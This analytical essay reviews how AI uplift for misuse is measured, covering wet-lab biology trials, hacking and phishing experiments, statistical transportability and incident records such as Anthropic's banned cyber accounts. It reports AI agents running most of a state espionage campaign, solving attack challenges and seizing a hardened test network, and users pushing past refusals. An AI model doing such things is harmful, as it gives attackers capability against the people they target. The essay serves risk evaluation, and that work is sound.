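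METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. The effect of mid-2025 models was clearly smaller. But doubling a low rate could still matter a great deal if many people were trying.

### What forecasters expected

Most people who predicted the results expected AI to help more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

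| | Finish without AI | Finish with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they misjudged how well beginners would do rather than how much AI would help. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, close to the pooled estimate, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so this may be due to chance.

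The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of people finished with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. These forecasters evidently see beginners' laboratory skill as only one of several parts of the risk, since a fivefold effect in a trial would only about double their initial estimate.

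They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### Why AI helped more at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. Ten people without a science background answered written biology questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had a science background and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI.

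The result was an odds ratio of 4.16, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds (successes divided by failures), which gives a larger ratio than comparing success rates. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, beginners scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while experts using the internet scored 22%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

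AI made no clear difference on one task, in which people scored 53% with it and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that contained the key method. They suspect that this turned a search for information into an exercise in reading, and so removed most of AI's advantage. (They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so the explanation is uncertain.)

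Safeguards don't explain the gap between the two studies. In the computer study, about 90% of AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The laboratory trial had the safety classifiers switched off, which should have made AI more useful there.

If AI supplies knowledge but not manual skill, that would explain why few people finished the laboratory work, but not why the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it was so small. Suppose that finishing takes both the right plan and manual skill, and that 10% of people have the skill. If AI raises the share with the right plan from 20% to 60%, completion stays low but triples, from 2% to 6%. For the ratio to be small, AI must have improved people's plans in the laboratory less than it improved their answers at a computer.

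There are two likely reasons. First, the control group had eight weeks and the whole internet apart from AI, so they had time to find much of what a chatbot could have provided on the first day. Second, video can show what healthy cells look like, or how to handle equipment without contaminating it, better than text can. Both arms in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

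The other reason is that the AI was often wrong. In the DNA task, people with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the controls did, but were no more likely to order the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Errors do more harm in a laboratory than on a computer test, because a wrong answer can waste days of work instead of losing one mark.

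Beginners also have trouble noticing the mistakes. When people in the computer study said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without. Participants in the laboratory did seem to notice that something was wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to think AI helped them less, while the controls became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

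Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that the laboratory result may not hold for newer models. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work, including on parts of the DNA task that the older models got wrong. Lack of hands-on skill may therefore not have been the only barrier, and the forecasters' 7% for a repeat in 2026 may be too low. No repeat has appeared, and better advice might still leave most beginners unable to finish.

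Nobody yet knows how to convert a score on a computer test into a success rate in the laboratory. In October 2026, UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced a grant to study the question.

### What ten people can show

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues is far too small to measure AI's effect. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, as did one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished.

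Staff also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the totals don't show what people could do alone. Most of the control group eventually finished, which left little room for AI to improve the completion rate.

The pilot was more useful for what the staff observed. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers switched to o1, a text model, which seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. A table of passes and fails would not show such failures, and a trial of 153 people could easily miss them if nobody were watching.

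Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should aim for detailed description, and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense because people vary too much. This goes too far, because a regulator who wants to know whether AI doubles the success rate needs an estimate with an uncertainty interval, which observing ten people can't provide. But their advice to divide the work into segments, and to let everyone attempt each segment even after failing the one before, would also help a large trial. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people couldn't start producing the virus until they had succeeded at growing cells, so the results for virus production partly reflect how well people grew cells.

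### Written plans and newer models

Researchers have mostly tested newer models in cheaper studies, in which people write plans and experts score them. The largest is an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had 527 participants with limited training. One group planned with a search engine, another had an unnamed pre-release model from the start, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with its help. At least four experts scored each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

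The study found no material uplift in biology. It counted uplift as material only if some measure of quality improved significantly, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. A model could therefore help a good deal with revision alone and still be counted as providing no material uplift. Only radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon added safeguards before wider release and reported that the model then fell below the threshold.

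Tests of other models suggest that AI has become more useful for planning, at least to experts. In a RAND study of models from summer 2023, cited in the Amazon paper, teams with AI produced plans no more viable than those of teams without it. OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found small gains in accuracy that were not statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4.5, AI roughly doubled experts' scores on a virus-related task. Its 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview involved 33 people with doctoral-level training in biology. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was significant, but the reviewers judged no plan fully workable.

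These results don't form a trend, because the tasks and scoring changed from one study to the next. The companies were also testing their own products, although Anthropic reported uplift, which is not a favorable result for the company. The larger problem is that nobody carried out the plans. Experts can judge whether a plan looks workable, but Hong and colleagues' trial shows how far people can fall short in practice.

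As of mid-2026, no published trial seems to have compared how experienced biologists perform in a laboratory with and without AI. This is probably the most important gap in the biology evidence, since people with some training need less help to become dangerous.

### METR's lessons from the laboratory trial

The most practical of the five lessons METR draws from the trial is about timing. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the laboratory trial took eight weeks to run, and four people had worked on it for more than a year. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way.

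METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker computer tests that companies can run on every model. Between trials, a company might release a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. METR thinks this is tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later. A company can't do that after releasing a model's weights, so the proposal doesn't cover open-weight models.

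Trials like this are limited less by money than by the number of people who can run them. This one cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading computer tests in biology. METR also argues that adding another model costs little once the participants are there. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can use it, but measuring the new model's own effect would require a separate arm, with perhaps another 75 people.

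It also cautions that trials of expert teams will be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Trial results depend on the users' skill at drawing out a model's ability as well as on the ability itself, so they may underestimate what practised users could achieve. The paper advises companies to start building safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take months to build.

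### Hacking with chatbots and with agents

The hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that made up a complete practice attack. AI made little measurable difference to whether participants finished a whole chain, and the effects were generally not significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. As in the laboratory, when almost nobody can finish a task, the results can rule out only a very large benefit from AI.

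On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among beginners and by 5 among technical participants. This fits a pattern from other fields in which AI helps weaker performers most, but the evidence is weak. Suppose the two skill groups were the same size, with about 40 beginners who had AI and 40 who didn't, and completion rose from 20% to 38%. The confidence interval for the gain would run from about zero to 37 points. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be even less certain.

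AI helped beginners most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, since AI seemed to help people get started more than it improved their performance throughout. Similarly, people with AI in the laboratory trial were more likely to begin tasks and got further through them, but they didn't finish more often. An early boost could matter more for real offenders than it did in these trials, because someone who gets started can come back the next day or ask other people for help.

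Beginners who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither figure is statistically significant. Both compare only people who finished, so the groups with and without AI may differ despite randomisation. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, their slow times would make the figures understate how much AI speeds up any one person.

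Refusals also hindered AI users. Of those who received one, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, so an offender with an unrestricted model might gain more than they did.

These results describe 2025 chatbots and went out of date unusually fast. Sperisen and colleagues' Claude Code agent solved all the same challenges in April 2026, only three months after the human trial ended. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge.

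The later test had no human participants, so it didn't measure uplift. But beginners without AI almost never finished the harder chains. If most beginners could install the agent and let it run, a repeat of the trial would probably find a very large effect on those chains. "Mostly insignificant" is a fair summary of how much AI helped people in late 2025, but it would be a poor guide to how much AI helps with hacking today.

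It is less clear what this means for attacks on real organisations, because the challenges used practice systems that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues think such tests are close to the point where every good model passes, and want new ones with defenders who can notice an attack and respond. In one run, an agent also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind. Anyone repeating the tests would need to reset the systems between attempts, or later agents would look more capable than they are.

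### How recipients respond to AI-written phishing

In phishing studies, researchers can instead randomise the people who receive the messages and measure what they do, which is closer to real harm than an expert's opinion of a plan. The experiment with 101 volunteers from the first section has since appeared in a journal as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues. It mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

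The volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails". The researchers told them only afterwards that the emails were phishing tests and that their clicks had been counted. This deception was necessary because people who expect phishing behave differently. But the volunteers were expecting emails from a study they had joined, which may have made them more likely to click than people who hadn't signed up.

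In the experiment, AI-written emails worked 4.5 times as well as generic spam. The confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 14, so the AI emails almost certainly worked better, but how much better is uncertain. The AI also researched each recipient, so the comparison doesn't show that its wording alone is more persuasive.

AI and expert emails both had click rates of 54%, but this doesn't establish that AI matched the experts, because the interval for the difference runs from about 28 points worse to 28 points better. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a large effect. That sample was big enough to compare AI emails with spam but far too small to compare them with expert emails. Detecting a 10-point advantage for AI over human experts would take about 375 recipients in each group.

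## Applying a trial result to real offenders

Volunteers in a trial have agreed to attempt a task, and the researchers decide how long they work on it. Offenders choose whether to attempt a crime, how often to repeat it and when to give up. AI can change any of these choices, so an effect found in a trial is not by itself an estimate of the change in the misuse rate.

Suppose each attempt to break into a network has a 5% chance of success, and a hacker normally gives up after three failures. His chance of getting in is about 14%. If an AI model keeps him going for up to ten attempts, his chance rises to 40%, although each attempt is no more likely to work. A trial that gave everyone one attempt would find a risk ratio of 1.0. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies' security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI.

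A trial can also make the change in risk look too large. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that if 50% of the beginners in a repeat of the laboratory trial finished, instead of 5%, the risk of a major outbreak would be only about four times as high (1.3% instead of 0.3%). Part of that risk comes from accidents and from people who need no help, so it would not rise if more beginners succeeded.

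### When an effect carries over

An effect is transportable if researchers can use a trial in one population to work out the effect in another, where they can observe people but not experiment on them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) formally defined the idea in *External Validity*. They complain that researchers readily list reasons why a result might not apply elsewhere but seldom state the assumptions under which it would.

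Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the New York effect is an average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's ages:

effect in the target population = sum over groups of (effect in that group in the trial × that group's share of the target population)

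*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) lists the conditions for applying a trial's result to a different population. Taking part in the trial must not itself change how well people do. People with the same measured traits must do equally well on average inside and outside the trial. This second condition cannot be tested with the trial's own data. Finally, every relevant type of person in the target population must have had some chance of taking part.

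All three conditions are doubtful for offenders. Volunteers work under observation, for pay and with no fear of arrest. The hacking trial recruited people to stand in for less skilled attackers, so reweighting its results cannot extend them to intelligence services. Reweighting also requires knowing the target population's traits. Medical researchers can get these from hospital records, but police records describe only the offenders who got caught.

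Most statistical methods correct only for differences between people. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists three other ways a study can differ from its target: setting, treatment and outcome. The hacking trial differed in all three because it used undefended practice systems, 2025 chatbots and an eight-hour limit.

Applying a trial result to real offenders also requires that the effect not depend on how many people receive the treatment. This is probably false for phishing, because recipients may grow suspicious of well-written, personal emails once every fraudster sends them. Degtiar and Rose cite evidence that an unrepresentative trial can give a less accurate estimate than a non-randomised study of the right population, so randomisation alone is a poor reason to prefer a trial to incident data.

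### Reweighting the hacking trial

On the easiest challenge in the hacking trial, AI added 18 percentage points to completion among novices and 5 among technical participants. If 30% of real offenders were novices and 70% were technical, the average gain would be:

0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.9 percentage points

The 30:70 split is invented, because nobody knows the true mix of technical offenders and novices. An even mix would give 11.5 points. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* describes methods for cases where researchers have measured a trait in the trial but not in the target population. The simplest approach is to try every plausible mix. Here the answer must lie between 5 points, if all offenders are technical, and 18, if all are novices.

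The trial's own uncertainty matters more than the skill mix. Suppose again that each skill group had about 40 people in each arm and that completion rose from 20% to 38% among novices. Suppose also that it rose from 40% to 45% among technical participants. The 95% confidence interval around the 8.9-point estimate would then run from about −7 to 25 points, which is wider than the range produced by changing the mix.

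The weights should also reflect how many attempts each group makes, because a misuse rate counts acts. If technical offenders each make four times as many attempts as novices, novices account for only about 10% of attempts, and the average gain falls to 6.3 points. A ratio should be calculated from the overall success rates. With the completion rates above and the 30:70 mix, overall success rises from 34% to 42.9%, a ratio of 1.26. Averaging the two groups' ratios instead gives 1.36, which is wrong because it gives too much weight to novices, who produce few of the successes that happen without AI.

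Skill may be the wrong trait to use. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that age determines how people respond to a treatment, but that researchers have measured only language skill, which is correlated with age. People in New York and Los Angeles with equal language skill may differ in age, so the effect found at each skill level in one city may not hold in the other.

In hacking, how much AI helps could depend on patience. Suppose AI adds 20 points for patient people and nothing for impatient ones. If a quarter of the technical volunteers are patient, their average gain is 5 points. If three quarters of technical offenders are patient, having kept at crime for years, their average gain is 15 points. Reweighting by technical skill would miss this difference because both groups have the same skill.

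### Chains of steps

Many attacks require several successive steps. The chance of completing them all is the product of the chances of passing each step after passing the earlier ones. If AI raises the chance at one step from 50% to 75% and changes nothing else, the attack becomes 1.5 times as likely to succeed. A 1.2-fold gain at each of five steps makes success about 2.5 times as likely, even though a trial of ordinary size would probably miss the gain at any single step.

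Rodriguez and colleagues traced where the 77 people with AI in the laboratory trial dropped out of the DNA task.

| Stage | People who passed | Share of those who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 of 33 | 88% |
| Succeeded at the bench | 12 of 29 | 41% |

Many of the 56 people (out of 60) whom the trial originally counted as choosing correctly had requested several materials and then, according to their notebooks, used the wrong ones. The original count had made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. If perfect advice had got all 60 through the two planning stages, and 41% had still succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, since people who chose badly may also have been worse at laboratory work.

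A gain at an early step doesn't help anyone finish if a later step remains impossible. This may be why AI could help novices start the hacking challenges while almost nobody finished the harder ones. The early gain can still matter once the later step becomes possible. Suppose AI has raised the chance of passing the first of two steps from 20% to 80%, but nobody can pass the second, so nobody finishes. If a new model then lets 10% of those who reach the second step pass it, 8% of the people who start will finish, compared with 2% if the first step had stayed as hard.

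Offenders may be able to complete a step that volunteers cannot. Volunteers in the laboratory trial had to work independently, whereas an offender can hire someone or buy a finished tool.

### People who would never have started

AI may also change the number of offenders. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, distinguishes AI that helps less skilled people start hacking or hack more from AI that strengthens sophisticated groups such as state-backed hackers. The first kind could increase the volume of crime even if the new hackers are not very good.

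Suppose 10,000 people a year try hacking out of curiosity, and 10% get far enough on the first evening to carry on, which makes 1,000 offenders. If AI raises that share to 15%, there are 1,500. Suppose each offender makes ten attempts. The original 1,000 succeed 2% of the time and commit 200 successful attacks, while the 500 newcomers succeed 1% of the time and add 50. The misuse rate has risen by 25%, although AI has made none of the original offenders more successful.

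A trial could estimate the rise from 10% to 15%, at least among volunteers. It could not estimate how many people attempt hacking, because everyone in a trial has already been recruited. That number might grow from 10,000 to 20,000 if people hear that AI makes hacking easy. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies focus on not enabling new would-be attackers. That seems sensible given where AI helped most in their trial, but the trial did not estimate how many such people there are.

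One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested studying gradual product launches. If a company releases a model in some regions before others for purely technical reasons, researchers can compare the regions, and the comparison includes people who would never join a trial. This method would work poorly for online crime because the victims often live far from the offender.

### Experts or novices

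Researchers disagree about whether trials should concentrate on beginners. One argument for studying experts is that they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a new model before beginners do. If regulators wait to act until beginners can complete dangerous laboratory work with AI, it may already have been helping trained people for years. Some past attackers were also trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to an army biodefence researcher.

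The usual reply is that beginners far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death, in a country of 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have biology doctorates. That gives about 300 willing beginners and 0.2 willing experts. If AI raises the experts' chance of being capable by 20 percentage points, it adds 0.04 capable attackers. To add as many among beginners, AI would need to raise their chance by only 0.013 points, or about one person in 7,500. No trial could detect so small a gain, so a null result among beginners doesn't show that experts matter more.

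This calculation assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to attack, which the historical cases give some reason to doubt. An expert's attack might also do much more damage, which a misuse rate doesn't measure. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the gap between beginners and experts is smaller than the case for studying experts assumes.

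The timing argument is a convincing reason to test experts early, but it doesn't show that experts will account for most of the added attacks. That depends on how many potential attackers there are at each skill level and what they intend, which no trial measures. METR's lessons from the laboratory trial suggest that a trial of beginners also provides some evidence about other threats, because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. But a model can improve in every field without helping every kind of user equally.

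Experts differ so much from each other that it helps to compare each expert's performance on matched tasks with and without AI. If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.6, this design needs only about a fifth as many people as a trial with separate arms. But people who use the AI first may carry what they learned into the second task. Randomising the order balances the two sequences but doesn't remove this carry-over.

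### Choosing and checking proxy tasks

A trial with the right participants may still use the wrong task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose choosing safe proxy tasks by measuring how closely they resemble the harmful task. Experts rate both tasks on 18 scales covering the thinking, fields of knowledge and resources each requires, and the risks involved. One formula combines the ratings into a similarity score, and a second converts that score into the probability that AI's uplift on the proxy predicts its uplift on the harmful task.

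In a worked example by Vaccaro and colleagues, making a harmless protein is the proxy for planning how to acquire dangerous biological materials. The proxy has a similarity of 0.78 to the real task and an 88% probability of being valid. These numbers are only illustrations, and Vaccaro and colleagues stress that the method still needs testing. With the values they assume, however, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. They also count a proxy as valid if the correlation between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task is at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 would explain only about 6% of the variation.

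Doubling all the weights in the similarity formula halves the score, so two teams can't compare scores unless they agree on a scale. In the example, the tasks differ most on the four risk ratings. This will usually be the case, because researchers choose proxy tasks that are safe.

Researchers would have to test the method on pairs of safe tasks. The method would be refuted if uplift on one task predicted uplift on the other no better for similar pairs than for dissimilar pairs. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power would take about 120 pairs, with uplift measured on both tasks in each pair. In the existing biology trials, AI helped beginners far more with questions at a computer than with work in a laboratory, so similarity ratings that put the two close together because both concern virology would have predicted wrongly.

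### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Researchers would take older models that have been through human trials and fit an equation:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

The β coefficients are the weights given to each benchmark in the prediction. A company could then put the new model's scores into the equation and run a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crossed a danger level.

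There are too few trials to fit such an equation reliably. Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists Anthropic's uplift ratios on a virus-related task as 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The ratios rise with each newer model, as expected under the proposal, but an equation with three benchmarks can usually fit three results perfectly even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with uplift. Each task also needs its own equation, because the same model with the same benchmark scores can have different ratios on different tasks. Opus 4's ratio was 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, compared with 1.82 on the virus-related task.

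A model's high test scores can also overstate how much it helps people. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet people with o3 in the laboratory trial finished no more often than the control arm, and the beginners Zhang and colleagues tested often scored lower than the models they were using.

Publishing predictions with 90% ranges before each new human trial would be a fair test of the method. If the results fell outside those ranges much more than a tenth of the time, the ranges would be too narrow. If the equation did no better than assuming that each new model gives the same uplift as the last, the benchmarks would not be improving the predictions. Until the method passes such tests, a low prediction is weak grounds for skipping a trial, though a high one could reasonably prompt a company to run one sooner.

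### Practice, safeguards and agents

Trial results also become outdated as people learn to use AI. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used AI might fail at first but succeed after six months of learning about it. METR adds that outsiders may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model, so the same model may eventually help offenders more than a trial found, unless companies tighten its safeguards.

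The trial result also needs reweighting because safeguards will restrict some offenders and not others. Suppose an unrestricted model adds 10 percentage points to an offender's chance of success and a model that often refuses adds 2. If a quarter of offenders can get the unrestricted model and the rest use the other, the average gain is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points. The true figure could be higher because offenders who take the trouble to get past safeguards may also make the most attempts.

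AI agents pose a larger problem, because they remove the limit of human working hours. A person who spends eight hours on each attempt makes five attempts in a 40-hour week. An agent that needs an hour per attempt, which is longer than Sperisen and colleagues' agent took on any challenge in the hacking trial, can make 168 in a week of running continuously, and ten copies can make 1,680. Real attacks would soon meet other limits, such as the number of vulnerable targets, how fast defenders respond and how much stolen data a criminal can sell. But the success rate of volunteers given eight hours is still weak evidence of what an offender could do with an agent that runs continuously.

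Money can also partly replace skill. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

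*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, December 2026) reported that two new OpenAI models had taken over a hardened practice network on their own, although its designers had planted no route for an attack. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the network as a simulation of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. For agents this capable, the split between novice and technical users may matter less than who can get access and how much computing they can afford.

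## Assembling a record of misuse incidents

Unlike trials, records of real cases include actual offenders, but only if someone noticed what they did. AI companies, journalists, police forces, survey researchers and security firms all collect cases, and each misses different ones.

### Detection as a fourth factor

The number of harmful acts that reach a record depends on the detection probability as well as on the three factors from the first section:

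recorded cases = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × detection probability

In the first section's example, AI makes offenders more successful and draws in new ones, so acts rise from 200 to 360 a year and the true rate ratio is 1.8. If the police detect 10% of acts in both years, recorded cases rise from 20 to 36 and the ratio is still 1.8, because a constant detection probability cancels out. But if detection improves from 10% to 15%, recorded cases rise from 20 to 54, a ratio of 2.7.

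The recorded counts of 20 and 54 are not enough to determine what happened, because the same counts would appear if acts had stayed at 200 and the detection rate had risen to 27%. The record can also understate an increase. If AI made fraud harder to notice and the detection rate fell to 5.6%, the record would show 20 cases in both years while the true number rose by 80%.

Detecting AI-assisted crime takes several steps. Suppose 80% of fraud victims realise what has happened, 14% of those report it, and 10% of the reports on AI-assisted frauds mention AI. The police then learn of AI's part in about one AI-assisted fraud in 90. If news stories about cloned voices raised the share of these reports that mention AI to 20%, the count of AI frauds would double even if the number of frauds stayed the same. The FBI's separate count of AI-related complaints is new, so part of any rise over the next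 few years will probably come from people getting used to the category.

### Accounts that AI companies ban

AI companies have records of what offenders asked the AI to do, which the police usually lack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help with preparation. 560 of them used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a network).

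A hacker appears in this dataset only if they chose Claude over a rival's model or an open-weight model on their own computer, and Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators noticed their account. The account also had to contain enough detail for analysts to match its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Guru and colleagues describe the 832 accounts as a subset of those the company banned, chosen because they had enough detail for this matching.

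Selecting for detail probably favours people who used Claude heavily. Someone who asked two questions and left, or a careful offender who spread the work over several companies' models, would rarely qualify. This selection may also help explain why 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since an agent that carries out a long task leaves a long record.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such components, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. The analysts chose addition to keep cases such as a user who has built working malware but has no known victim. With hypothetical component scores of 30, 30 and 0, this user would get 60, the same as a user who had attacked a company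 and scored 20 on each component.

That is reasonable for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it makes the score a poor measure of the misuse rate, which counts acts. Guru and colleagues themselves say that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

### From 33% to 56%

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rating rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that their activity is riskier. The first conclusion doesn't follow, because a share of selected accounts doesn't measure the number of hackers. The second may be right, but Guru and colleagues concede that better detection "may have contributed to this increase".

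A rough calculation suggests that detection of riskier accounts would have to improve about 2.5-fold to explain the whole rise. Suppose each half-year had 1,000 low-risk and 500 riskier accounts, and that Anthropic at first caught and documented 20% of both kinds. The file would contain 200 low-risk and 100 riskier accounts, or 33% riskier. To reach 56% with the same users, the company would have to document about 51% of the riskier accounts while still documenting 20% of the others. That is a large improvement, but a conceivable one for a company that was working to detect the most worrying users.

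The scoring could also have contributed, because Anthropic's safety classifiers feed into the score and, when the components are added, an investigator who finds more evidence about the same person will usually give a higher number. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, about 45% of all accounts were rated medium or higher. That would put the cut-off near the middle of the distribution, where a small change in scoring could move many accounts across it.

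Guru and colleagues cite changes in what users asked for as evidence of a real change. Account discovery, which usually means the hacker is already inside a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts are modest compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier accounts. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques hardly changed. But the score also covers things a list of techniques leaves out, such as impact, so part of the rise is probably real. Anthropic could find out more by having analysts score a random sample of accounts from both halves with the same tools, without telling them the dates.

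### A file that contains only AI users

All 832 users had AI, so even a perfect score couldn't show what AI added. Finding out whether it made them more dangerous would require comparing them with similar hackers who worked without it over the same period.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The company takes the small gap as a sign that AI now does the technical work for unskilled people. That may be true, but nobody measured the gap among hackers without AI. The selection of accounts could also have narrowed the gap, since an unskilled user who tried only one or two techniques would be less likely to have left enough detail to be included.

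Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. But at that time investigators mostly inferred techniques from traces on victims' computers. This file lists what people did or requested in their AI sessions, and asking for help with a technique is much easier than using it successfully against a real company.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

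The most dangerous actor in the file, with a risk score of 100, was a state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic disclosed the group's campaign in November 2025. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and had it carry out most of an espionage operation, from finding weaknesses to choosing which data to take, with people stepping in only at a few key moments. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

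This case involved 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors used and fewer than several low-risk actors used. It stood out for how much the AI did without help, which has no entry in the ATT&CK catalogue. The case would therefore have looked ordinary in a database that recorded only techniques.

The total also depends heavily on what one counts. This case is one actor in Anthropic's file but would be several incidents in a list of victims. Without Claude, a state that wanted these secrets would probably still have used people to try to steal them, perhaps from fewer targets. The campaign proves that AI can do most of the work in a successful attack, but we can't tell from it how many of the break-ins happened only because of AI.

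### Starting from attacks instead of accounts

OpenAI has published descriptions of individual operations it stopped, such as the phishing group's operation in the first section. These descriptions give more context than a score does, but the company chooses which cases to describe, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

Google has a different source of evidence because it owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire after a break-in. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) describes the ransomware attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, in which criminals locked a victim's files, and usually stole data too, to extort money. AI is a small part of the report. One criminal service reportedly included an AI-assisted chat for talking to victims, and another allegedly used AI to find what would put the most pressure on victims.

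Unlike Anthropic's record, a record of attacks can include cases both with and without AI. But investigators who examine the program that ran on a victim's network often can't tell whether a chatbot helped write it. Mandiant's cases also leave out victims who never called in an outside firm.

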